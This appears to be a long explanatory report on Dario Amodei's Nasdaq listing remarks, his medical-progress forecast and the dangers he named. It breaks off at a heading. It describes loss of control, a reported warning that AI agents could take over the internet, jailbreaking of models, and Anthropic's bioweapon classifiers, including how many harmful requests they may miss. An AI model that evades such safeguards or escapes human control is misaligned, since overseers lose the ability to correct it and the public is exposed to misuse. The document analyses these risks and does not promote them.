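# The dangers Dario Amodei named alongside his November 2026 forecast of faster medical progress

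## What Amodei said at Nasdaq on 19 November 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI chatbot Claude. He founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president, and five other people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, says the founders left because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), which draws on the prospectus, the legal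 document that describes a company's business and risks to buyers of its shares.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The company and some existing shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81.3 billion. Anthropic had earlier given investors a range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Singh's *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (2026). About $79.4 billion of the total was due to the company before fees. The sale was a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so the buyers got a little over 5% of it. Trading began on Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which gave Anthropic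 a market value of about $1.75 trillion.

Amodei spoke in New York that morning, shortly before he and his sister rang the opening bell. Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) notes that protesters outside called for a freeze on AI. Anthropic later shared his remarks, and the technology news site TechCrunch published a transcript. Webindia123's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, is one of the fuller press accounts. It quotes Amodei's forecast and pledge but only paraphrases the dangers.

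### The forecast and the "early results"

Amodei said he believed that "sufficiently powerful AI", working with people, could "compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". This forecast is now known as the *compressed century*, after a phrase in an essay he wrote in 2024. He uses the term *powerful AI* to mean AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods.

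The sentence is more guarded than the headlines about it. Amodei said "could", and he made the result depend on sufficiently powerful AI and on people working with it. He also did not say when the decade would start. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that in October 2024 he had made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI. A reader who counts the decade from November 2026 may therefore expect the result earlier than he forecast.

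Amodei said that researchers were finding they could do research with Claude in a fraction of the time it would have taken a few years earlier. He mentioned protein folding (how a protein takes on its three-dimensional shape), drug design, cancer genetics and the administration of clinical trials. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results." He added that experiments and trials "will still take time", although he expected AI to speed them up substantially. He presented the compressed century as something he believed such time savings could lead to, not as something already under way.

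He also had a personal reason for the forecast. His father, Riccardo Amodei, died of a disease for which a much better treatment arrived a few years later. His son says the chance of a cure then rose to about 95%. Singh puts the gap at three or four years, but that figure comes from an earlier podcast interview, not the bell speech. The story shows how a delay in medicine can hurt a family, but it isn't evidence that AI can shorten the delay, because the treatment that came too late for Riccardo Amodei was developed at medicine's ordinary speed.

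### The dangers

In ANI's paraphrase, Amodei said Anthropic recognised the risks that individuals or nation-states might misuse increasingly powerful AI, that it might disrupt the economy, and that people might lose control over it. EconoTimes, which cites the TechCrunch transcript, lists the same dangers in almost the same words, also without quotation marks. The two accounts agree closely enough to establish which dangers he named, but the wording is the reporters', so they don't show whether he said "losing control" or "loss of control".

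The same caution applies to "human risks", a phrase from Open Magazine's headline that ANI's account does not attribute to Amodei. The magazine's summary, directly under the headline, instead lists misuse, economic disruption and loss of human control. "Human risks" is also a poor label because it does not distinguish harm that people do with AI from harm that an AI system does against people's wishes.

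*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and it can happen even when the system works exactly as designed. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes, even if nobody asked it to do anything harmful. Economic disruption can happen without either. If AI does useful work well and cheaply, the people who used to do that work may lose their income or bargaining power.

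Reducing one of these dangers can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. An AI system that obeyed every instruction would be unlikely to escape its operators' control, but it would be very useful to a terrorist. A system that refused all dangerous requests and never resisted correction could still put office workers out of their jobs. The medical forecast is most closely tied to misuse because biology is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can help or harm people. A system that is good at designing drugs also has a good deal of information about what harms the body.

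Amodei also mentioned some of Anthropic's past work on safeguards against biological and cyber risks, methods for testing *alignment*, and ways of examining how its models behave. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, so this work mainly addresses loss of control, while the safeguards mainly address misuse. ANI reports no comparable measure against economic disruption, and it is hard to see how one could be built into a model. Amodei said the most difficult safety work was still ahead.

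He then argued for such work in general terms, saying there was a "gigantic difference" between a future in which "we pay little attention to safety" and one in which "we are obsessed with safety". This comparison leaves open how good the better future would be, so it is compatible with a wide range of views about how dangerous AI is. Someone could accept it and still think that even the safety-obsessed path is too risky to take.

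Amodei also doesn't say in that sentence who "we" are. If he meant Anthropic alone, the company's care would do little about models that other companies train. His answer is what he calls a "race to the top", in which the whole industry builds increasingly capable systems while keeping to strong safety standards. That requires other companies to share the obsession, so the value of Anthropic's example depends on how its rivals behave.

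### The text of the pledge

In his two-sentence pledge, Amodei said that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". It would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" and that they "will remain under human control". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the training or release of AI models so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In an essay posted on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued at length for pacing *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, reports his warning that without a slowdown, AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet. Amodei thought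 that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He said in September that Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone. The other parts required coordination across the industry and with governments, including authoritarian ones. His pledge at Nasdaq is narrower because it committed only Anthropic.

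Within that limit, the wording is strong in some respects. It covers training as well as deployment, so Anthropic could not keep the promise by building a model of doubtful safety and withholding it from customers. That is the right scope if the worry is loss of control, because a system can cause trouble inside the company before any customer uses it. The promise also has no time limit. Amodei named the commercial and political pressures he expected, which makes it easier to tell later whether he gave way to them.

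But the pledge depends on the word "confidence", and it does not specify whose confidence counts, how much is enough, or what evidence would produce it. It also includes no outside judge and no penalty. If Anthropic's leaders became confident quickly, they could train and release models quickly without breaking the pledge, and an outsider who thought them overconfident could point to nothing in the text. A pledge with a threshold, such as a named test that a model must pass before training continues, would be easier to check. But tests for AI models go out of date fast, so a threshold would also be easier to get wrong, which may be a reason to prefer the looser form. With the looser form, the public has to trust the company's judgement when its commercial interest is largest.

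The pledge also covers some of the dangers on Amodei's list better than others. It explicitly includes human control, and it covers misuse if "safe" includes safety from what users may do. Neither clause covers economic disruption. Slower releases would give workers and governments more time to adjust, but only as a side effect, because a model that Anthropic had every reason to think safe and controllable would meet the condition as soon as it was ready, whatever its effect on employment.

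Amodei also said that the company's stronger finances after the share sale would strengthen its commitment to responsible development. Critics doubt this, and McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports their view that public ownership will test that commitment.

### What he said elsewhere

Several other statements by Amodei circulated in the same weeks and are easy to mistake for parts of the speech. In an interview with the business channel CNBC on the day of the listing, he compared pacing to driving well below a car's top speed. Huamani's report includes this comparison, but it was not part of the remarks at the bell.

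The boldest medical claims come from a separate video of about 42 minutes, which Anthropic released for prospective investors about a week before trading began. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports in its headline that he promised an end to cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade. EconoTimes gives a milder version, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would cease to be major unsolved challenges for medicine in less than ten years. Even that goes further than the Nasdaq forecast, which was about the speed of progress and did not include a claim that AI would defeat any particular disease. It is therefore wrong to criticize the Nasdaq forecast as a promise to cure cancer, though that criticism may be fair to the video.

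### The longer list of January 2026

Amodei had described the dangers much more fully ten months earlier, in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". He asked readers to imagine that a country of tens of millions of geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appeared, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. The table lists his five concerns beside the dangers he named at Nasdaq, as the press reported them.

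| Danger in the January essay | What it covers | Counterpart at Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting autonomously | AI systems pursue aims of their own against people's interests | Loss of control |
| Misuse for destruction | Individuals or small groups use AI to cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons | Misuse by individuals |
| Misuse to seize power | Governments or other powerful actors use AI to dominate everyone else | Misuse by nation-states, in part |
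| Economic disruption | People lose work, and wealth gathers in few hands | Economic disruption |
| Indirect effects | Very fast change does harm even if the AI is safe and nobody misuses it | None |

Amodei's shorter list includes most of the January one, but one distinction it loses is between misuse for destruction and misuse for domination. A lone attacker with a biological weapon and a government with an all-seeing surveillance system call for different defences. Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests may stop the attacker, but it does little about a state that trains its own models.

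The short list also names fewer actors who might use AI to gain too much power. In January Amodei included AI companies among them, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to write. His phrase at Nasdaq, "individuals or nation-states", leaves them out. That may be only because the speech before the bell was short. Still, the omission is conspicuous on a day when investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, and its new shareholders had more reason to ask about corporate power than about any other danger on the longer list.

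Indirect effects are the only category from Amodei's January essay with no counterpart in the Nasdaq remarks, and also the category closest to the medical forecast. He used the term for things that might go wrong as a consequence of good advances, and rapid progress in biology was one of his examples. A century of medicine in a few years might greatly lengthen lives, and it might bring the power to alter human biology or raise human intelligence, with effects on society that nobody has had time to think through. Rapid medical progress is therefore one source of danger in the essay, but in the Nasdaq remarks, as reported, it is only a benefit and the dangers come from elsewhere. This makes the benefits and dangers look more separate than Amodei thought they were in January.

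It is harder to judge from press accounts how Amodei balanced benefits and dangers. ANI's report has three sentences on medicine and one listing the dangers, while Anthropic's safety work and the pledge take up more space than either. These proportions are weak evidence about the speech because they reflect what the agency considered news. They do suggest that most readers saw the forecast and the pledge, but only a list of the dangers with little explanation.

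In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of powerful AI, partly because companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists. He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial expression for praising what one already owns. That is especially hard to avoid at a stock exchange on the morning of a share sale. He did name dangers there, which many executives would have left to the lawyers. But a company selling shares has to describe its risks in the prospectus anyway, so mentioning them briefly at the podium carried little risk for him and is weak evidence of how heavily he weighs them.

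## The promised benefit: a century of medical progress in ten years

Amodei first made the forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he guessed that AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He called the result the "compressed 21st century". The 5-10 years would begin when powerful AI arrived, which he thought might happen as early as 2026 but could take much longer. He warned that everything he was saying could easily be wrong.

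### From the essay to the opening bell

EconoTimes points out that his goals in 2024 differed by disease. He expected AI to eliminate most cancers, though some rare or difficult ones might persist. For Alzheimer's disease, he emphasized prevention because existing brain damage could be hard to undo. He also wrote about better treatments for heart disease and about curing or preventing most mental illness.

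Later versions were shorter and bolder. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes two. In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview, Amodei said that AI working with the best scientists might fit the whole century's medical progress into five to ten years, and might even double the human lifespan. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

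Between those two statements, on 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". In the same post, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, he called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said he thought most people found it deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that he was answering critics who blamed his own warnings for public hostility to AI. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly deliver advances and the public still distrusts them.

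Less than three months later he used the cliché himself. In the investor video of 10 November he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and he thought this would take less than a decade. He gave the more careful version at Nasdaq nine days later.

| Occasion | What AI would bring about | Time allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years | The count starts when powerful AI arrives |
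| *60 Minutes* interview | A century of medical progress | 5 to 10 years | AI works with leading scientists |
| Essay, September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases | The next 5 to 10 years | None reported |
| Investor video, 10 November 2026 | Four groups of diseases become "relics of the past" | Less than a decade | None in that sentence |
| Nasdaq, 19 November 2026 | A century of scientific and medical progress | A decade, with no start date | "Sufficiently powerful" AI works with people |

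In 2024 Amodei wrote that on an aggressive timeline his predictions would come true in 7 to 12 years, which means between late 2031 and late 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in late 2036, so the date moved less than the wording suggests. But the 2024 forecast was conditional on powerful AI coming soon, and in the 2026 video investors heard the date without that condition.

The forecast's scope did grow. A disease becomes a relic only when hardly anyone gets it, as with smallpox, and that takes much more than a cure. Amodei knew this in 2024. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* quotes his guess from that year that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. If he was right, many people would still be dying of curable cancers at the end of the decade. The Nasdaq version also covers science as a whole,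 not just biology.

Investors also received a letter from Anthropic's seven co-founders with the company's original filing for the share sale. In the letter, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *Can AI cure cancer?*, the co-founders wrote that AI would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" diseases that include cancer and Alzheimer's. They listed more diseases than the video does but promised less about each.

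### How AI would speed up biology

Amodei starts by asking how much more intelligence would help with a given task, much as economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Similarly, greater intelligence helps a great deal with some tasks, but in others something else soon becomes the limit.

Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that does everything a human biologist does. It would decide which experiments to run, carry them out through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invent new methods of measurement. A data centre could run a great many of these at once. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them because they think of it as a tool for analysing existing data, and bad data lead to bad analysis. Amodei calls this the most common misunderstanding of his view.

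What Amodei calls his crucial claim is that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as CRISPR, which lets researchers edit genes. He thinks many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

His reasons come from the history of the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Small, unpromising projects have often beaten expensive ones. And because many discoveries don't depend on one another, many virtual biologists could pursue them at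 the same time.

The CRISPR example supports his argument, because nobody needed a bigger laboratory to have that idea sooner. His example of mRNA vaccines counts against it, because their inventor already had the idea and the scientific community failed to support the work for years. More intelligence would produce more good ideas, but it would not by itself make grant committees or drug companies quicker to recognize them, and they would have far more proposals to sort through. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which neglected observation of the 1980s was worth following up, because the thousands that led nowhere have been forgotten.

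The numbers also depend on how much other progress follows from the big discoveries. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress, and AI multiplies that half by ten while everything else continues at its old pace. Total progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and a century of it would take about 18 years. Amodei gets to a decade by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the discoveries. Whether it does depends largely on the steps between making a discovery and treating patients with it.

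### The limits he concedes

Amodei acknowledges that intelligence can't speed up every part of medical research. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies in people often take years, or decades if they measure long-term effects. Good data are also scarce. He recalls that the large amounts of protein data he collected as a biologist didn't show which type of cell a protein came from or which part of the cell it was in. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to change one thing without disturbing others. Clinical trials add paperwork and regulation, some of which he considers unnecessary.

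For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. Some experiments have to follow others, and each needs a minimum amount of time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many lines of work could then run in parallel.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, rather than because of red tape. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work very well move faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If AI finds much better drugs, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish.

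Statistics support part of Amodei's answer. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. That makes a trial cheaper and easier to fill, but not always shorter. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and cases soon appeared among volunteers who received the placebo. Dementia develops over many years, so even a drug that prevented every case of Alzheimer's would need a long trial in healthy people, unless doctors agreed to trust an early sign in the blood or brain. Amodei hoped to prevent Alzheimer's, so his answer is weakest for one of the diseases he mentions most.

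### How long one drug takes

Much depends on the trials. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, puts drug development at 10 to 12 years. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, quotes Rich Law, a critic of the video, who allows five to eight years for clinical work. For example, a drug that takes 12 years might need 5 for laboratory work and then 7 for human trials and regulatory review.

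If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, that stage takes 6 months instead of 5 years. The drug then reaches patients in 7.5 years instead of 12, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. For a tenfold gain overall, the drug would have to reach patients in 1.2 years. That leaves a little over eight months for all human trials and review, which is less time than the COVID vaccines needed.

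This is a harsh test, though, because Amodei forecast the total amount of progress. Medicine could also advance faster if researchers developed many more drugs at once, even if each took years. In a simple model, AI lets researchers start ten times as many equally good drugs every year and cuts the laboratory stage to six months. The 12 years' worth of drugs already in development all come out within the decade. New drugs arrive at ten times the usual rate, but only after the first of them gets through its trials.

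| Human trials and review | Total time per drug | New drugs in the first decade, in years' worth at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years, as now | 7.5 years | 37 |
| 3.5 years | 4 years | 72 |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 97 |

With trials at their present length, the decade yields a bit more than a third of a century's worth of drugs. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far short of a full century's worth. The total comes close to a century's worth only if trials shrink to about a year. Amodei's forecast therefore depends mostly on his remark that strong drugs need about a year. The model also optimistically assumes that hospitals could find the staff and volunteers for ten times as many trials.

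### What his father's death adds

In New York, Amodei told the story of his father Riccardo, a leatherworker, for whom a better treatment came three or four years too late. Singh compares that delay with the billions raised in the share sale and asks how much of that time Anthropic can help a scientist save. In the argument, the story is an example of how delays in research kill people, and the same logic implies that any pause in building AI would also lead to deaths.

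It also supports a more modest claim than the one Amodei attached to it. AI that speeds up only the laboratory work could benefit a family like his enormously, even if it doesn't compress a century of progress into ten years. If the treatment followed the schedule in the example above, doctors were probably already testing it in people when his father died. Had the laboratory stage taken six months instead of five years, the treatment would have arrived four and a half years earlier, perhaps just in time to save him.

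### What scientists objected to

People who develop drugs or treat patients responded quickly to the video. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, collected many other reactions from X, some of which were only mockery, though several contained an argument.

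One objection is that too little data exist. Law wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology, and that AI would probably help produce "a few better drugs slightly faster". Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, similarly called the map of biology "largely a blank page". Amodei argues in his essay that a virtual biologist would collect the missing data as well as analyze what exists. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks of AI as a data-analysis tool. But the new data would have to come from experiments on cells, animals and people, and Amodei himself lists the speed of experiments as a limit. Progress could therefore be fast if the gaps are few and AI can choose the right experiments to close them, but not if Law's 1% is even roughly right and most of the remaining biology matters.

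The other argument concerns trials. Ricks thought that getting proof from randomized trials in people would take the longest, and he expected progress to be "steady and incremental". Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an AI bull, pointed to steps that developers cannot skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with regulators. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, noted that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, like HIV. The essay's reply is that stronger drugs would need smaller trials. This addresses Ricks's point better than Wong's, because a drug factory takes time to build however well the drug works.

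Some of these critics have a stake in the outcome. An executive whose company spends billions on drug development has reason to doubt that a newcomer will transform it, though he also knows better than most why it takes so long. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, is harder to discount on those grounds, because he described himself as "very optimistic" about what AI will do for health and still called cures for all these diseases within ten years impossible.

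Almost all of the critics Marcus quotes were answering the video. They make a strong case against a fixed date but a weaker one against the essay, because none of them argues in detail about what powerful AI could do. Someone could agree with Topol about 2036 and still expect the compressed century to come later.

### Evidence from the clinic

By October 2026 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Several were in human trials, which run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in as many as 3,000.

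The most informative case so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The biotechnology company Insilico used AI to find both the drug and its target, a protein called TNIK. In a Phase 2a trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

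That is encouraging, since patients with the disease normally lose lung function and don't regain it. But each group had only about 18 patients, the margins of error for the two results overlapped, and the researchers had designed the trial mainly to test safety. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. Only a much larger trial can settle the matter, and one is now under way. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported the move to Phase III in July. In September, 15 months after the earlier results were published, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had taken a dose. AI may have found the drug quickly, but clinical testing has not moved at anything like ten times the normal speed.

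Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, finds that the few AI drugs to reach trials have tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. An early advantage also matters less than it seems. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder pass Phase 3, so about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If every AI drug passed Phase 1 and then did no better than the others, that number would rise only to about 9. Most drugs fail because they don't work well enough in patients, and no one has yet shown that AI can predict that. For example, Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial.

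Laboratory results are stronger, though further from patients. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and earned its creators a Nobel Prize. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle because it solved in a few years a problem that had resisted decades of modelling. He acknowledges that it is a narrow tool, and knowing a protein's shape is only one early step towards a drug. Shrivastav reports that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was less positive about the field. Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on analysing 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug. It is hard to say how much this proves without knowing when Vertex did the evaluation or what it asked of the firms, but it suggests that getting from good predictions to a usable drug is difficult even with AI's help.

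Anthropic's founders gave investors a different kind of evidence when they wrote that their company's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". This is useful, and it shortens the part of drug development that most needs shortening. But if it saved three months after each of three trial phases, a drug that takes 12 years to develop would still take more than 11.

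The FDA should decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib, the drug closest to becoming the first approved medicine from AI. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. Approval would be good news for patients but weak evidence for the compressed century, since nothing like a virtual biologist was involved.

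All the drugs now in late trials, including those that fail, also date from years ago, when researchers had far weaker AI. Most drugs begun with the AI models of 2026 will finish trials in the 2030s unless trials get faster, so trial results can't yet confirm or refute what Amodei expects of powerful AI.

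## Misuse by individuals and by states

The virtual biologist that Amodei describes would work for anyone who rented, owned or stole it. Most users would want ordinary things, including cures. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the rest, treating individuals and governments separately. An individual who wants to kill a great many people usually lacks the skill. A government already employs skilled people, but it needs many of them to go along with its plans.

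### Motive and skill

Killing on a large scale takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. Amodei observes that very few people have had both, and he suspects that having one makes the other less likely. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and therefore a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but can't make a pathogen.

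The exceptions are famous partly because they are rare. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have organized the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one.

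Amodei fears that AI will supply the missing ability. A model could guide an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as tech support helps a customer who doesn't understand computers. Such guidance worries him more than any particular fact a model might reveal, because complicated laboratory work often goes wrong and an amateur can't tell why. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

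A hypothetical example shows why even a small chance per person concerns him. Suppose that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding each year. The world should then expect one such attack per century on average. If AI triples each person's chance, the expected gap between attacks falls to about 33 years. If the better odds also tempt ten times as many people to try, it falls to just over three years. The danger therefore depends as much on how many people try as on how much AI helps each of them.

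### Why cures and weapons share a science

Amodei promises the most good from AI in biology, which is also the field where he most fears misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about its model Claude Fable 5, gives two examples of dual use. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone planning to poison people might ask an AI model for much the same help with such work as a researcher would, and a competent poisoner would pose as a researcher.

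Mirror life is a more extreme example. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and scientists can in principle build their mirror images. Medicines made this way might last longer in the body. But Amodei warns that a complete mirror-image organism might be indigestible to everything that normally breaks down living matter, and so could spread without limit. Scientists who raised the alarm in 2024 thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI far more capable than the models of early 2026 might find out how to make them much sooner. Much about the bacteria's likely effects is uncertain.

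The danger therefore grows with the promised benefit, and it may grow faster. Faster laboratory work doesn't shorten a drug's human trials or regulatory review. A weapon doesn't have to be safe or win a regulator's approval, so an attacker could get the full benefit of the faster work while drug companies were still recruiting patients.

Some of the limits that slow medicine would also slow an attacker. A terrorist would have to wait just as long for cells to grow, and would have to work in secret without a drug company's staff, equipment and suppliers. These obstacles could outweigh the advantage AI gives an attacker for a long time. But they protect people only as long as practical laboratory skill stays scarce, and Amodei expects AI to provide that skill.

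### How much AI helps an amateur

Sceptics told Anthropic in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google. Amodei answers that an internet search never provided certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of that year AI models were clearly giving information beyond what Google could offer for some steps. The sceptics then objected that models could explain theory but couldn't help anyone obtain a weapon. Amodei replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests showed that models might be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

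Tests of this kind generally compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources, such as the internet. The ratio means little without the success rate without AI, which Amodei does not give. Tripling that rate could mean a rise from 1% to 3%, with nearly everyone still failing, or from 30% to 90%. The meaning of the ratio also depends on what counts as success, because an amateur with an AI model may write a plan that impresses experts and still fail in the laboratory.

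The number of steps AI helps with matters even more. If a process has five steps and an amateur has a 20% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If AI triples the chance at one step, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. If it triples the chance at every step, the overall chance is about 1 in 13. A model that helps throughout could therefore add far more to the danger than one that removes a single obstacle. In January 2026, Amodei thought models were approaching the point where they could help throughout. He wrote that, without safeguards, they might soon take someone with a degree in another science or in engineering through the whole process.

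By August Anthropic was making firmer claims. It wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that it could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic sells the models, so it has some reason to exaggerate the danger, which makes them sound impressive, and some reason to play it down, since safeguards annoy paying customers. Its actions are better evidence of what it believes. It released its new model with almost all biology questions blocked, which would be a large sacrifice to make just for publicity.

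### The safeguards and their cost to researchers

Anthropic's first defence against misuse is training. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological weapons. But all models can be jailbroken, or made to break their rules, so in mid-2025 the company added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Amodei writes that for some models the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users.

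When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch the classifiers were so broad that they flagged even requests for help understanding a lab result. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. It then rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%.

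About 15 of every 100 such fallbacks remained after the change. Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The compressed century depends on this kind of work. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, but in August 2026 the company was withholding Fable 5's full abilities from the people best placed to use them to develop medicines.

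The 85% also describes only one kind of error. A classifier can block a harmless request or miss a harmful one, and making it less strict to block fewer harmless requests tends to make it miss more harmful ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it doesn't say how many the new version misses, which is the figure that matters most for public safety.

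Verification screens people by who they are rather than by what they ask. That should exclude most disturbed loners, but it would probably have admitted Bruce Ivins, whose job was biodefence research. Someone like Ivins needs AI less because he already has the skill, though Amodei worries that AI could help experts do more damage too.

Other companies may also choose not to use classifiers. Amodei credits some with using them, but nothing required them to when he wrote his essay. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its safeguards although everyone would be safer if none did. Classifiers also work only while a company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Amodei therefore wants laws, starting with one that requires companies to disclose their safety practices. He is generally sceptical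 of international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because dictatorships don't want epidemics either.

### Barriers outside the model

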